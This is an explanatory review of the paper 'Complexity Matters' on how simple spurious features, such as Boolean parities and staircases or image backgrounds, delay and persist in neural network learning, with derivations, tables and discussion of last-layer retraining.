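# "Complexity Matters" by Qiu, Kuang and Goel: how easy misleading features affect what neural networks learn

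## The question, the paper and its test data

A spurious correlation is a pattern in training data that usually goes along with the right answer but does not determine it. A neural network that learns it can do well on data like its training data but badly where the pattern doesn't hold. A common test case is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land.

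The core feature here is the bird's appearance, a function of the input that fully determines the label. The background is a spurious feature because it agrees with the label in most training examples but does not determine it. Images on which the two features agree form the majority group, and the rest, such as a mallard in a bamboo forest, form the minority group. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network (ResNet50) on this set, it classified every training image correctly and reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

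Researchers often explain such failures by simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-based training to settle on simple functions. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour is enough for most pictures but fails on polar bears, while shape works for almost all of them but needs a more complicated boundary between the classes. In the paper's experiments on synthetic data, where simple and complex features both predicted the label perfectly, networks used only the simplest feature. That result leaves open how much simpler a misleading feature must be, and how closely it must track the label, before it interferes with learning the true rule.

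*Complexity Matters* (2024), by Qiu, Kuang and Goel of the University of Pennsylvania, takes up that question. They presented an early version at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on the mathematics of machine learning and published the full paper at ICML 2024, another of the field's main conferences. In the workshop abstract, they already reported that simpler or more strongly correlated spurious features slow the learning of the core feature, and that networks retain the spurious features afterwards. In the ICML abstract, they added two observations about how the features develop during training. The full paper has five findings. Spurious features delay core learning, the network splits into separate subnetworks for the two features, and it retains the spurious feature when the correlation is strong. The paper also explains why retraining the last layer helps and shows that popular debiasing methods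 fail in harder cases.

### Earlier measures of simplicity

Before this work, papers often described spurious features as "easier" than core features without a common measure of ease. Shah and colleagues counted the straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to separate the classes. A feature needs one piece if its positive and negative values lie on opposite sides of a single point, and four if they alternate over five intervals.

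Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues used noise instead in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020). They represented each feature as a single bit, added random noise to both, and compared the amounts of noise. In their default simulation, the noise on the core feature had a hundred times the variance of the noise on the spurious one. This makes the spurious feature more informative per example, but the function a network has to compute is equally simple for both features.

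In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished how reliably a feature indicates the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they called availability. They made a feature more available by scaling it up or giving it more pixels in an image, and found that networks could prefer the more available feature even when it was less reliable.

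In a newer proposal, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) use the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. For very wide networks this kernel stays fixed during training, and its eigenfunctions are patterns that the network learns at separate speeds, faster for larger eigenvalues. In their analysis, shortcuts are the patterns with large eigenvalues. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, instead measure simplicity by description length. In their theory, a network moves from a shortcut to a more complex feature once there is enough training data for the better fit to outweigh the longer description.

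Qiu and colleagues measure complexity by how long gradient-based training takes to learn a feature and by the pattern of learning. This risks circularity, because if "simple" means "quickly learned", the claim that networks learn simple features first is nearly a tautology. The paper largely avoids the problem by using families of functions whose difficulty rises with their degree, a number the experimenter fixes beforehand. The researchers can then study how a spurious feature of one degree affects the learning of a core feature of another. Natural images have no such number, and *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) notes that it remains unclear exactly what makes a feature of a photograph easy or difficult to learn.

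### Parities and staircases

In both families, each input is +1 or -1. A parity of degree d is the product of d of these inputs. The parity of degree 2, x1x2, is +1 when the two inputs are equal and -1 when they differ, which is "exclusive or" (XOR). The parity of degree 3, x1x2x3, is -1 exactly when an odd number of its inputs are -1.

Parities are hard to learn because knowing only some of the relevant inputs doesn't help predict the label. Suppose the label is x1x2x3 and a learner knows that x1 and x2 matter. Over random inputs x3 is +1 half of the time, so x1 and x2 alone predict the label no better than chance. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) state the general fact that two parities over different sets of inputs have zero correlation on uniform data. A guess that contains all but one of the right inputs is therefore 50% accurate, the same as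 a guess that contains none of them. The number of candidate sets also rises quickly with their size. Among 20 inputs there are 190 pairs, 4,845 sets of four and 184,756 sets of ten.

Goel co-wrote that earlier paper, and *Complexity Matters* builds directly on its analysis. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parities of degree 2 to 4 and found that the number of training steps grew roughly as n^O(d), where n is the number of inputs and d is the degree. For a fixed number of inputs, this is exponential growth in the degree. It is close to a known lower bound for a broad class of algorithms that includes noisy gradient descent. The gradient carries a very small signal that favours the right inputs from the start, and training amplifies it long before the error begins to fall, so the networks were not searching at random.

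A learner can do better than chance on a staircase function after finding only some of its inputs. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared x1x2x3 with the sum x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3. Qiu and colleagues take the sign of such a sum, so the answer is always +1 or -1. For the input (+1, -1, +1), the three terms are +1, -1 and -1, which add up to -1, so the answer is -1. On random inputs the three terms behave like three independent coin flips and the sign is their majority vote, so a learner that looks only at x1 is right 75% of the time. Once the network responds to x1, it needs to find only one more input to use the term x1x2, and it can then find x3 in the same way.

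A parity takes much longer to learn than a staircase of the same degree. In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) estimate that, with n inputs, learning a single product of degree d takes about n^(d-1) steps and learning a full staircase takes about n. These estimates are for the sums before taking the sign. With 100 inputs and degree 4, that is a million steps against a hundred, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The general rule is a conjecture, which they prove for a class of functions on Gaussian inputs and support with experiments on ±1 inputs. Raising a staircase's degree adds short stages to the learning, so its learning time grows only polynomially with degree, whereas raising a parity's degree multiplies the time for the whole search.

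A measure based on training time can distinguish a parity from a staircase over the same four inputs, which some other measures cannot do. Both functions have short descriptions. As Abbe and colleagues point out, a method with a fixed kernel needs on the order of n^4 examples for either one, because the number depends only on the degree. Only a network that changes its internal features during training can exploit the steps of the staircase.

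Qiu and colleagues regard staircases as closer to real data, where learning also tends to happen in stages. They checked that taking the sign keeps a contribution from every term and leaves the learning curves similar. With an odd degree, +1 and -1 are equally common, but with an even degree the terms can tie, and the definition counts a tie as +1. A staircase of degree 14, which the paper uses as a core feature, therefore gives +1 on about 60% of random inputs, which matters for later calculations.

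### Building the dataset

Each example is a list of n values, each +1 or -1, divided into three blocks. The core function f_c takes the core inputs and outputs the label. The spurious function f_s takes the spurious inputs. The remaining inputs affect neither function. The blocks don't overlap, so the experimenter knows which feature a given weight in the network is used for.

To correlate f_c and f_s, "Complexity Matters" divides all possible inputs into those on which the two features agree and those on which they disagree. It draws each training example from the first group with probability λ, the confounder strength, and from the second with probability 1 - λ. Inputs within each group are equally likely. The features are uncorrelated when λ is 0.5 and always agree when it is 1.

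The same distribution has a second description. If at least one of the two functions is balanced between +1 and -1, exactly half of all inputs agree. An equal mix of the two piles is then just uniform data, and Qiu and colleagues use this to rewrite the distribution:

P_λ = λ · P_agree + (1 - λ) · P_disagree = 2(1 - λ) · P_uniform + (2λ - 1) · P_agree

A tiny case makes this concrete. Let the label be the parity x1x2, let the spurious feature be the single input x3 (a parity of degree 1), and set λ = 0.9. The formula gives 20% uniform data and 80% data on which the features agree. Three inputs have eight possible patterns:

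| x1 | x2 | x3 | Label x1x2 | Group | From the uniform 20% | From the agreeing 80% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | majority | 2.5% | 20% | 22.5% |
| +1 | +1 | -1 | +1 | minority | 2.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| +1 | -1 | +1 | -1 | minority | 2.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| +1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | majority | 2.5% | 20% | 22.5% |
| -1 | +1 | +1 | -1 | minority | 2.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| -1 | +1 | -1 | -1 | majority | 2.5% | 20% | 22.5% |
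| -1 | -1 | +1 | +1 | majority | 2.5% | 20% | 22.5% |
| -1 | -1 | -1 | +1 | minority | 2.5% | 0% | 2.5% |

The four majority patterns add up to 90% and the four minority patterns to 10%, as λ = 0.9 requires. The uniform part is twice the size of the minority group because half of all uniform examples agree by chance and so fall in the majority group.

Each input is +1 half of the time, so no input's distribution on its own reveals a correlation with the label. Neither x1 nor x2 alone is correlated with the label, but their product has correlation 1 with it, and x3 has correlation 2λ - 1 = 0.8. A network that copies x3 is right on 90% of the training data without having learned anything about the true rule. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) mathematically analyses the same kind of pairing, an XOR rule with a linear spurious feature.

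### The network and the measures

The standard experiment trains a two-layer network with 100 neurons by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each batch of 64 examples. The loss is cross-entropy, which penalises wrong answers more heavily the more confident they are. Most experiments use the online setting, with fresh examples at every step, so the network cannot memorise its data. An "epoch" in this setting just means 10,000 examples. In the finite setting, Qiu and colleagues train the network repeatedly on a fixed set of 20,000 to 60,000 examples. Typical pairs are a spurious parity of degree 4 with a core parity of degree 10, and a spurious staircase of degree 7 with a core staircase of degree 14, both at λ = 0.9.

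To see what a network has learned, Qiu and colleagues test it on uniform data, where the two features are unrelated. The core correlation is the average of f_c(x) times the sign of the network's output. Each correct answer counts as +1 and each wrong answer as -1, so the average ranges from -1 to 1. The spurious correlation is the same average with f_s in place of f_c. In the tiny case, the network that copies x3 has spurious correlation 1 and core correlation 0.

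The paper equates core correlation with mean group accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the majority and minority groups, though strictly one is a rescaling of the other. Uniform data contains the two groups in equal parts, so mean group accuracy is (1 + core correlation)/2. A core correlation of 0 corresponds to 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. The paper's threshold for having learned the core feature, a correlation of 0.95, corresponds to 97.5%.

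These figures describe only the network's answers. A network may compute a feature internally but give it little weight in the output, and the decoded correlation is meant to detect this. Qiu and colleagues freeze the layers below the last one, record their activity on up to 2,000 examples from balanced data, and use logistic regression to fit a new last layer that predicts either f_c or f_s. They then measure the correlation on a further sample. If the network that copies x3 also had neurons from which a new last layer could recover x1x2, its decoded core correlation would be high even though its core correlation was still 0.

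Later researchers have reused both the data and this measure. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) uses them to compare stochastic gradient descent with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. With 50 inputs, a core staircase of degree 8, a spurious feature of degree 1 and λ = 0.9, Adam produced higher test accuracy, a higher decoded core correlation and a lower decoded spurious correlation than stochastic gradient descent. The interference from an easy spurious feature therefore depends on the training method as well as on the two functions.

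## How an easier misleading feature delays the true rule

Suppose the label is a parity of ten inputs, and a parity of four other inputs agrees with it on 90% of the training examples. When Qiu and colleagues trained their standard network on such data, its answers first matched the four-input parity almost completely. At that stage the network had not learned the ten-input parity at all. It learned that parity only much later.

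### Measuring the delay

Qiu and colleagues counted the epochs a network needed to reach a core correlation of 0.95 and compared this with the count when the features were uncorrelated (λ = 0.5). They ran each of the main comparisons 30 times. They always used 20 inputs in total, so the core parity on its own was equally hard in every comparison. With degrees 4 and 10, six of those inputs are irrelevant.

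Easier, lower-degree spurious parities caused longer delays, but even a spurious parity nearly as hard as the core one slowed learning. Results also varied widely between runs when λ and the spurious degree were both high.

The number of epochs needed to learn the core parity changed little with the strength of the correlation until λ reached about 0.8, then rose steeply. Yet the network eventually learned the core parity perfectly even at λ = 0.99, where copying the spurious parity is wrong on only one training example in a hundred. With an unlimited supply of fresh examples, the spurious feature therefore slows learning but doesn't prevent it.

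The spurious feature does more harm when the training set is finite. With 20,000 fixed examples, many runs ended with a low core correlation, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights. With 40,000 examples, high values of λ still clearly reduced final performance. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a spurious feature probably raises the number of examples needed to learn the core feature, as well as the time. Minority examples are scarce in these sets. A set of 20,000 contains about 2,000 of them at λ = 0.9 and about 200 at λ = 0.99.

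### Images and pretrained networks

Qiu and colleagues tested how the spurious feature's difficulty affects learning using Domino images, each of which joins two small pictures. The core task was to tell trucks from cars in a photograph in one half. The other half held the spurious feature, which agreed with the label 95% of the time. This feature came from one of three tasks, which were, from easiest to hardest, telling a handwritten 0 from a 1, a 7 from a 9, and a dress from a coat.

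For ResNet-50 networks that started from random weights, harder spurious tasks reduced final performance less. This agrees with the parity results, but the evidence is weaker because the difficulty of the three tasks has no numerical measure like parity degree, and there were only 10,000 truck and car images. Core correlation stayed well below 0.9, so the networks never fully learned the core task.

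By contrast, networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, kept a low spurious correlation throughout training, and neither the difficulty of the spurious task nor a higher λ affected them much. This is probably because pretraining had already supplied much of the core feature. Qiu and colleagues point out that pretrained networks often have a very high decoded core correlation from the start, which makes them poor subjects for studying how features develop. Starting weights matter even more on Waterbirds, where networks with random starting weights fail to learn the core feature at all.

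### The head start at the first training step

The theoretical explanation begins with the first gradient, computed before the network has learned anything. A neuron whose weights all start at +1 is active when more inputs are +1 than -1, so it computes a majority vote of the inputs. The gradient for the weight on input xj depends on the average product of the label and xj over the examples that activate the neuron.

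Multiplying the label by xj leaves a product of nine inputs if xj is one of the ten core inputs, because xj cancels, and a product of eleven if xj is irrelevant. The gradient therefore differs between core and irrelevant inputs only to the extent that the majority vote correlates differently with products of nine and of eleven inputs. Its correlation with a product of k inputs is the majority function's Fourier coefficient ξ_k.

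The spurious parity adds a signal of the same kind. For this first step, training on the correlated data is equivalent to training on uniform data with f_c + (2λ - 1)f_s in place of the label. At λ = 0.9, this is the core parity plus 0.8 times the spurious parity. Qiu and colleagues derive the following gaps between the gradient on each type of input and the gradient on irrelevant inputs, up to a common sign, where s and c are the two degrees:

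Spurious inputs: (λ - 1/2) · (ξ_{s-1} - ξ_{s+1})

Core inputs: 1/2 · (ξ_{c-1} - ξ_{c+1})

The size of ξ_k falls roughly as n^(-(k-1)/2), so a lower degree gives a much larger gap. The coefficients alternate in sign over odd k, so when the degree is even, the sizes of the two terms in each bracket add.

The paper gives no numerical example, but the standard formula for the majority function provides one. It requires an odd number of inputs, so take 21. For a spurious parity of degree 4, ξ₃ is -0.00927 and ξ₅ is 0.00164. They differ by 0.0109, and multiplying by 0.4 gives a gap of about 0.0044 at λ = 0.9. For the core parity of degree 10, ξ₉ is 0.00029 and ξ₁₁ is -0.00024, which gives a gap of about 0.00027. The signal for the spurious inputs is thus about 16 times as strong. The same calculation for other spurious degrees gives:

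| Spurious degree | Spurious gap at λ = 0.9 | Ratio to the core gap | λ at which the gaps are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.074 | 278 | 0.501 |
| 4 | 0.0044 | 16 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.00087 | 3.3 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.00034 | 1.3 | 0.82 |

Qiu and colleagues suggest that the delay sets in only above a certain λ partly because of this crossing point and partly because high values of λ make it harder for training to undo what the spurious neurons have learned. For degrees 4 and 10, however, the gaps are equal at a λ of only 0.52, far below the 0.8 at which training times began to rise. The head start explains why the network learns the spurious parity first, but it doesn't explain why the delay for this pair begins only at 0.8.

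A larger gradient at the first step doesn't guarantee that the network will learn the spurious parity, so Qiu and colleagues prove that it does for a layer-wise training procedure adapted from Barak and colleagues. The procedure takes one large step on the first layer, sets the weights with small gradients to zero, and then trains only the last layer. When the core degree is much higher than s, it learns the spurious parity from about n^O(s)/λ examples. The theorem doesn't directly cover the networks in the experiments, because their two layers were trained together.

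### The weaker gradient that follows

The next step is to find the output of a network that has learned only the spurious feature. Suppose it gives a margin γ in favour of the spurious answer. Cross-entropy loss treats this as a probability φ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(-γ)) that the answer is correct. The spurious answer is correct on a share λ of the examples, so the average loss, up to a constant factor, is:

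-λ · log φ(γ) - (1 - λ) · log φ(-γ)

Setting the derivative to zero gives φ(γ) = λ, so γ = log(λ/(1 - λ)). The best such network therefore assigns the spurious answer a probability of λ, which is how often that answer is correct in the data. Its margin is log 9, or about 2.2, at λ = 0.9 and about 4.6 at λ = 0.99.

This confidence weakens the training signal for everything else. Under cross-entropy, each example affects the rest of the network in proportion to the probability that the current output assigns to the wrong label. For majority examples this probability is 1 - λ, and they make up a share λ of the data. For minority examples it is λ, and they make up a share 1 - λ. Each group contributes λ(1 - λ), so the total is 2λ(1 - λ). Without a spurious correlation, the probability is 1/2 for every example at the start of training, and the total is also 1/2. Dividing one total by the other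 gives the factor by which the spurious feature multiplies the core gradient:

4λ(1 - λ)

The factor is 0.96 at λ = 0.6, 0.84 at 0.7, 0.64 at 0.8, 0.36 at 0.9 and 0.04 at 0.99. It falls slowly at first and then quickly, which matches the measured training times better than the crossing point does, but it has no sharp threshold. The two groups now have equal influence even though one is much larger, so the spurious feature drops out of the remaining gradient, which points towards the core feature. This is consistent with the network eventually succeeding at λ = 0.99.

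The spurious degree doesn't appear in this factor, but it affects the delay by determining how early the reduction begins. As a rough illustration, suppose a network needs 100 epochs to learn the core parity alone and its progress is proportional to the gradient. If it learns the spurious feature after 5 epochs at λ = 0.9, the remaining progress takes 95/0.36 epochs, for a total of about 269. If it learns the spurious feature after 50 epochs, the total is about 189. The harder spurious feature therefore causes a shorter delay, about 89 epochs instead of 169.

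The derivation assumes that the network divides cleanly into two parts. One part gives exactly the optimal spurious output, while the other has not yet learned the core feature and outputs close to zero. Qiu and colleagues observed such a division in their experiments but did not prove that training produces it. The factor also applies only when the network starts learning the core feature. In their numerical calculations, the slowdown became milder as the network's confidence in the core feature grew.

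The spurious part may not be stable under every training method. In experiments with a high learning rate, *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) found that neurons dominated by the spurious feature often did not remain dominated by it.

### A proof for a simple pair of features

LaBonte and Muthukumar, in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a two-layer network from its random starting weights, with stochastic gradient descent training both layers together on fresh examples. They avoid both the layer-wise procedure and the assumed division, but their task is much simpler, with XOR as the core rule and a single input as the spurious feature.

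Their analysis divides training into three phases:

- **Phase Ia** is very short. In each neuron, the weight on the spurious input takes the same sign as the neuron's output weight, so that the two can reinforce each other.
- **Phase Ib** brings exponential growth of the spurious weights. The core weights can grow at a similar relative rate, but the constant push that gets them started is smaller by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of inputs. By the end of this phase, the network's answer on almost every example is simply the value of the spurious input.
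- **Phase II** takes up most of the training. The network now has large margins on majority examples, which slows the growth of the spurious weights. The same margins suppress the core weights exponentially.

The theorem covers a training period that would be long enough to learn XOR if the spurious input carried no information. At the end of this period, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group as d grows. The theorem doesn't cover longer training, so it is consistent with the eventual success that Qiu and colleagues observed at λ = 0.99.

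The proof also requires the minority share, 1 - λ, to shrink towards zero faster than 1/log d. In Phase II, the spurious weights grow at a relative rate of about λ - φ(m), where m is the network's average margin. They stop growing when φ(m) = λ, which happens at the balance point derived earlier, m = log(λ/(1 - λ)). If the minority share stays constant as d grows, this margin stays finite, which limits how much the core rule is suppressed. The proof requires the margin to keep growing throughout the phase, which is possible only if minority examples become rarer as d grows.

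LaBonte and Muthukumar rely on simulations and a simplified model when the minority share is constant. They simulated networks with 100 inputs and 10 neurons. When the minority share was large enough, the spurious weights grew and then shrank, and several neurons began to learn XOR around step 500.

In their simplified model, a single neuron has already reached the spurious balance point, and its core weights then grow exponentially at the rate 2λ(1 - λ) · log(λ/(1 - λ)). The factor 2λ(1 - λ) is the same total that Qiu and colleagues obtained. The logarithm appears because both features share the neuron's output weight, so a stronger spurious feature also speeds up the core weights somewhat. The rate is about 0.40 at λ = 0.9 and 0.09 at λ = 0.99, so the core feature takes more than four times as long to overtake the spurious one at 0.99.

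LaBonte and Muthukumar describe their theorem as a formal proof that easier spurious features slow the learning of the core feature. The theorem proves this for only one pair of difficulties, compared with learning XOR alone. It doesn't show how the delay changes as the spurious feature becomes harder, which was the main variable in the parity experiments. Their theory also implies that the learning of the two features overlaps in Phase Ia. For two other findings of "Complexity Matters", the split into separate subnetworks and the persistence of the spurious feature, they offer only simulations.

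### Other optimisers and architectures

All of this theory concerns plain gradient descent, in which a larger gradient produces a proportionally larger step. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of its gradient's size, which removes much of the advantage of a larger gradient. *The Rich and the Simple* proves a related result for two-layer networks on data with two informative directions. Under gradient descent, all neurons align with one direction, and the network learns a straight boundary. A simplified form of Adam that uses only the gradient's sign moves equally far in both directions and learns a bent boundary that uses both. This may explain why Adam learned the core feature better than stochastic gradient descent on the Boolean data. But Adam doesn't remove the interference. Qiu and colleagues used it in their Domino experiments and still found that easier spurious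 tasks did more harm.

The architecture also matters. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are stacks of fully connected layers. Each feature was the parity of half the bits in a string, so a 16-bit feature is a parity of degree 8. Paren controlled how often each feature agreed with the label.

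With a single noisy feature, Transformers did better than MLPs when the feature and label disagreed, while MLPs did better on long strings. The MLPs often memorised noisy training sets instead of finding the parity. Transformers had more trouble with complex features, and more data could make this worse when the number of training steps was fixed. After 10,000 steps on 8,000 examples, they reliably learned 16-bit features, but when every example was new, they failed on features longer than 10 bits. With 80,000 examples of an 18-bit feature, even their training accuracy was only 51%. It reached 100% with ten times as many steps, so the additional data had slowed training without making the rule unlearnable.

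*Trapped by simplicity* (Peters and colleagues, 2026) found that transformers can learn several common functions, including parities, from noisy inputs, but generally fail to learn randomly chosen functions of a few inputs. For such functions, the best predictor on noisy data is usually less sensitive to changes in single inputs than the true rule is. Transformers tend to learn functions with low sensitivity, so they learn that predictor instead of the true rule. Here, noise in the inputs creates a misleading simple solution without a separate spurious feature.

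Paren also tested competing features. In one experiment, a parity of 8 bits that agreed with the label 85% of the time competed with a parity of 6 to 12 bits whose reliability varied. With at least 80,000 examples, both architectures learned to use the more reliable feature even when it was the harder one, much as networks eventually did in the parity experiments of Qiu and colleagues.

A harder test combined one feature that always agreed with the label with five easy features that each agreed 60% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both the MLPs and the Transformers fitted the training data almost perfectly but struggled to use the reliable feature once it had 10 or more bits. When the easy features had only 2 bits each, the failures began when the reliable feature had 14 bits. Fresh examples helped the MLPs, but the Transformers often did worse with them. The misleading correlations may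 not be the only cause of these failures, because the five easy features also added many inputs to search through. The results also do not isolate the effect of architecture, because the Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLPs and used different learning rates and regularisation.

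## Why retraining only the last layer helps

A network trained on Waterbirds can misclassify a waterbird in front of trees even when its internal features describe the bird well. The fault may lie only in the last layer, which adds up the features and can give the background too much weight. Refitting that layer alone can then correct the error, as Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed. Their method, which they named deep feature reweighting, has four steps:

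1. Train the network in the ordinary way on all the training data.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
3. Assemble a small balanced set in which every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common. Kirichenko and colleagues kept all validation examples from the smallest group and sampled equally many from each of the others.
4. Fit a new last layer to this set by logistic regression, with an ℓ1 penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

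Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the last two steps ten times with different samples and averaged the resulting weights. Earlier researchers had retrained last layers on the training data to help with rare classes. Kirichenko and colleagues found that held-out examples worked much better.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel tested the method on Waterbirds and three other standard datasets. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 1% of the training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and in CivilComments, whether an online comment is toxic.

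| Dataset | Spurious feature | Worst-group accuracy, before and after | Average accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments | mention of a social group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

Group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains the whole network to do better on its worst group, reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. It needs group labels for all the training data, whereas last-layer retraining needs them only for the small balanced set. The averages fell because they weight each group by its share of the training data, where the spurious feature usually helps predict the label.

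### Evidence that the core feature is already there

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Waterbirds networks on birds against a plain grey background. A network trained at λ = 0.95 had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary images and 93.7% on the grey ones. Even for a network trained without any minority examples (λ = 1), accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94%. But these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have had good bird features before they were trained on Waterbirds.

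The Domino images are a better test because those networks started from random weights. At λ = 0.95 and 0.99, a new last layer recovered the core feature almost as accurately as a network trained without the spurious half of the image. At λ = 1, the original networks got every example in their worst group wrong. A new last layer still did well when the core task was telling 7 from 9 or coats from dresses, but not when it was the harder task of telling cars from trucks.

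A follow-up paper, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022), used last-layer retraining to compare the features that different training methods produce. Ordinary training gave features about as good as those from methods designed to protect minority groups. The choice of architecture and pretraining had a large effect on feature quality.

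### Separate neurons for the two features

Retraining the last layer can reduce the network's reliance on the spurious feature without losing the core feature only if that layer receives the two in separable form. Qiu and colleagues found that their networks largely keep the two features separate. In the two-layer Boolean networks at λ = 0.9, some neurons developed large weights on the spurious inputs early in training and kept them. The neurons that later learned the core feature were among those that had not developed these large weights early.

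"Complexity Matters" found this split with both parities and staircases. It also found the split in a four-layer network, where core neurons in one layer took their input mainly from core neurons in the layer below.

A short calculation suggests why neurons that have learned the spurious feature don't switch to the core feature. Suppose such a neuron's weights on the core inputs are too small to affect whether it is active. If the rest of the network responds equally strongly to every core pattern, the gradient on those weights averages to zero, so the neuron stays dedicated to the spurious feature. Qiu and colleagues point out that a small network may therefore have too few neurons left to learn the core feature.

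Input weights are much less informative in image networks. There, the researchers retrained the last layer twice, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious one, and counted the neurons with weights above a threshold. They then removed the neurons that appeared in both counts and measured the correlations again:

| Dataset | Core neurons | Spurious neurons | Shared neurons | Core correlation, before and after removal | Spurious correlation, before and after removal |
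|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 0.834 → 0.779 | 0.826 → 0.816 |
| Domino | 86 | 81 | 5 | 0.804 → 0.800 | 1 → 1 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 0.814 → 0.792 | 0.578 → 0.542 |

The largest loss was for the core feature on Waterbirds, where accuracy fell from 91.7% to about 89%. The shared neurons were therefore not essential for either feature.

The small overlap is weaker evidence of separation than it appears, because choosing neurons at random would produce overlaps at least as small. A standard ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons feeding its last layer. If 135 and 72 of them were chosen at random, about 5 would appear in both sets. The overlap expected by chance is about 3 for Domino and 10 for CelebA. The counts are evidence against the network relying on the same few neurons for both features, but they don't show that training actively separates them. The Boolean networks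 provide stronger evidence of separation.

### How retraining changes the weights

Qiu and colleagues then measured the average last-layer weight on each kind of neuron in the Boolean tasks, before and after retraining:

| Task and retraining data | Core weight | Spurious weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, before retraining | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.58 |
| Parity, original data | 0.57 | 0.16 | 3.56 |
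| Parity, balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 57 |
| Staircase, before retraining | 1.38 | 0.77 | 1.79 |
| Staircase, original data | 0.17 | 0.08 | 2.13 |
| Staircase, balanced data | 0.17 | 0.01 | 17 |

The core weights were the same, to two decimal places, after retraining on either kind of data. Only the spurious weights differed, and they almost vanished on balanced data. The ratios of 57 and 17 are imprecise because they divide by a weight rounded to 0.01, but the direction of the effect is clear.

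Retraining on the original data also raised the ratio, though only slightly for staircases. The researchers say this kind of retraining uses a heavy ℓ1 penalty, which shrinks all weights and can remove weaker ones. The penalty may therefore account for much of the improvement from retraining on the original data.

### Why the spurious feature persists

Retraining the last layer can help because networks sometimes keep the spurious feature after learning the core one. With parities of degree 4 and 10, Qiu and colleagues found that whether they keep it depends on λ. At around λ = 0.6, the decoded spurious correlation and the weights of the spurious subnetwork declined as the network learned the core feature. At high λ, both stayed high after long training, even with a penalty on large weights.

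Their explanation treats the network's output as the sum of two parts. The core part gives a margin γ_c in favour of the core answer, and the spurious part gives a margin γ_s in favour of the spurious answer. The margins add on majority examples and oppose each other on minority examples, so the average loss is:

-λ · log φ(γ_c + γ_s) - (1 - λ) · log φ(γ_c - γ_s)

Results on real images give this account some support. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's output for an image was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone.

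To find the best spurious margin for a given core margin, set the derivative with respect to γ_s to zero:

λ · φ(-γ_c - γ_s) = (1 - λ) · φ(γ_s - γ_c)

The left side is the majority group's push towards a larger spurious margin, and the right side is the minority group's push towards a smaller one. Solving the equation gives these values of γ_s:

| λ | γ_c = 0 | γ_c = 2 | γ_c very large |
|---|---|---|---|
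| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.28 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.92 | 2.30 |

The first column is the starting value log(λ/(1 - λ)) from the analysis of the delay. The last column is exactly half of it. When γ_c is large, -log φ(z) is close to e^(-z), and the loss becomes approximately:

e^(-γ_c) · [λ · e^(-γ_s) + (1 - λ) · e^(γ_s)]

The core margin now only scales the whole expression, so it no longer affects the best value of γ_s. Minimising the bracket gives γ_s = ½ log(λ/(1 - λ)).

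"Complexity Matters" states that the spurious margin γ_s tends to 0 as the core margin γ_c grows without limit, and that the spurious feature persists because real training stops before γ_c becomes infinite. This is wrong, because the paper's own loss gives γ_s a non-zero limit whenever λ is above 0.5. γ_s becomes negligible only relative to γ_c. The correction strengthens the paper's claim that the spurious feature persists, since the best spurious margin stays above zero however long training continues.

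The factor e^(-γ_c) also slows any decline in the spurious margin γ_s towards the limit. Each additional unit of core margin γ_c divides the gradient on γ_s by about 2.7, so a spurious margin that starts too high may stay high for a long time.

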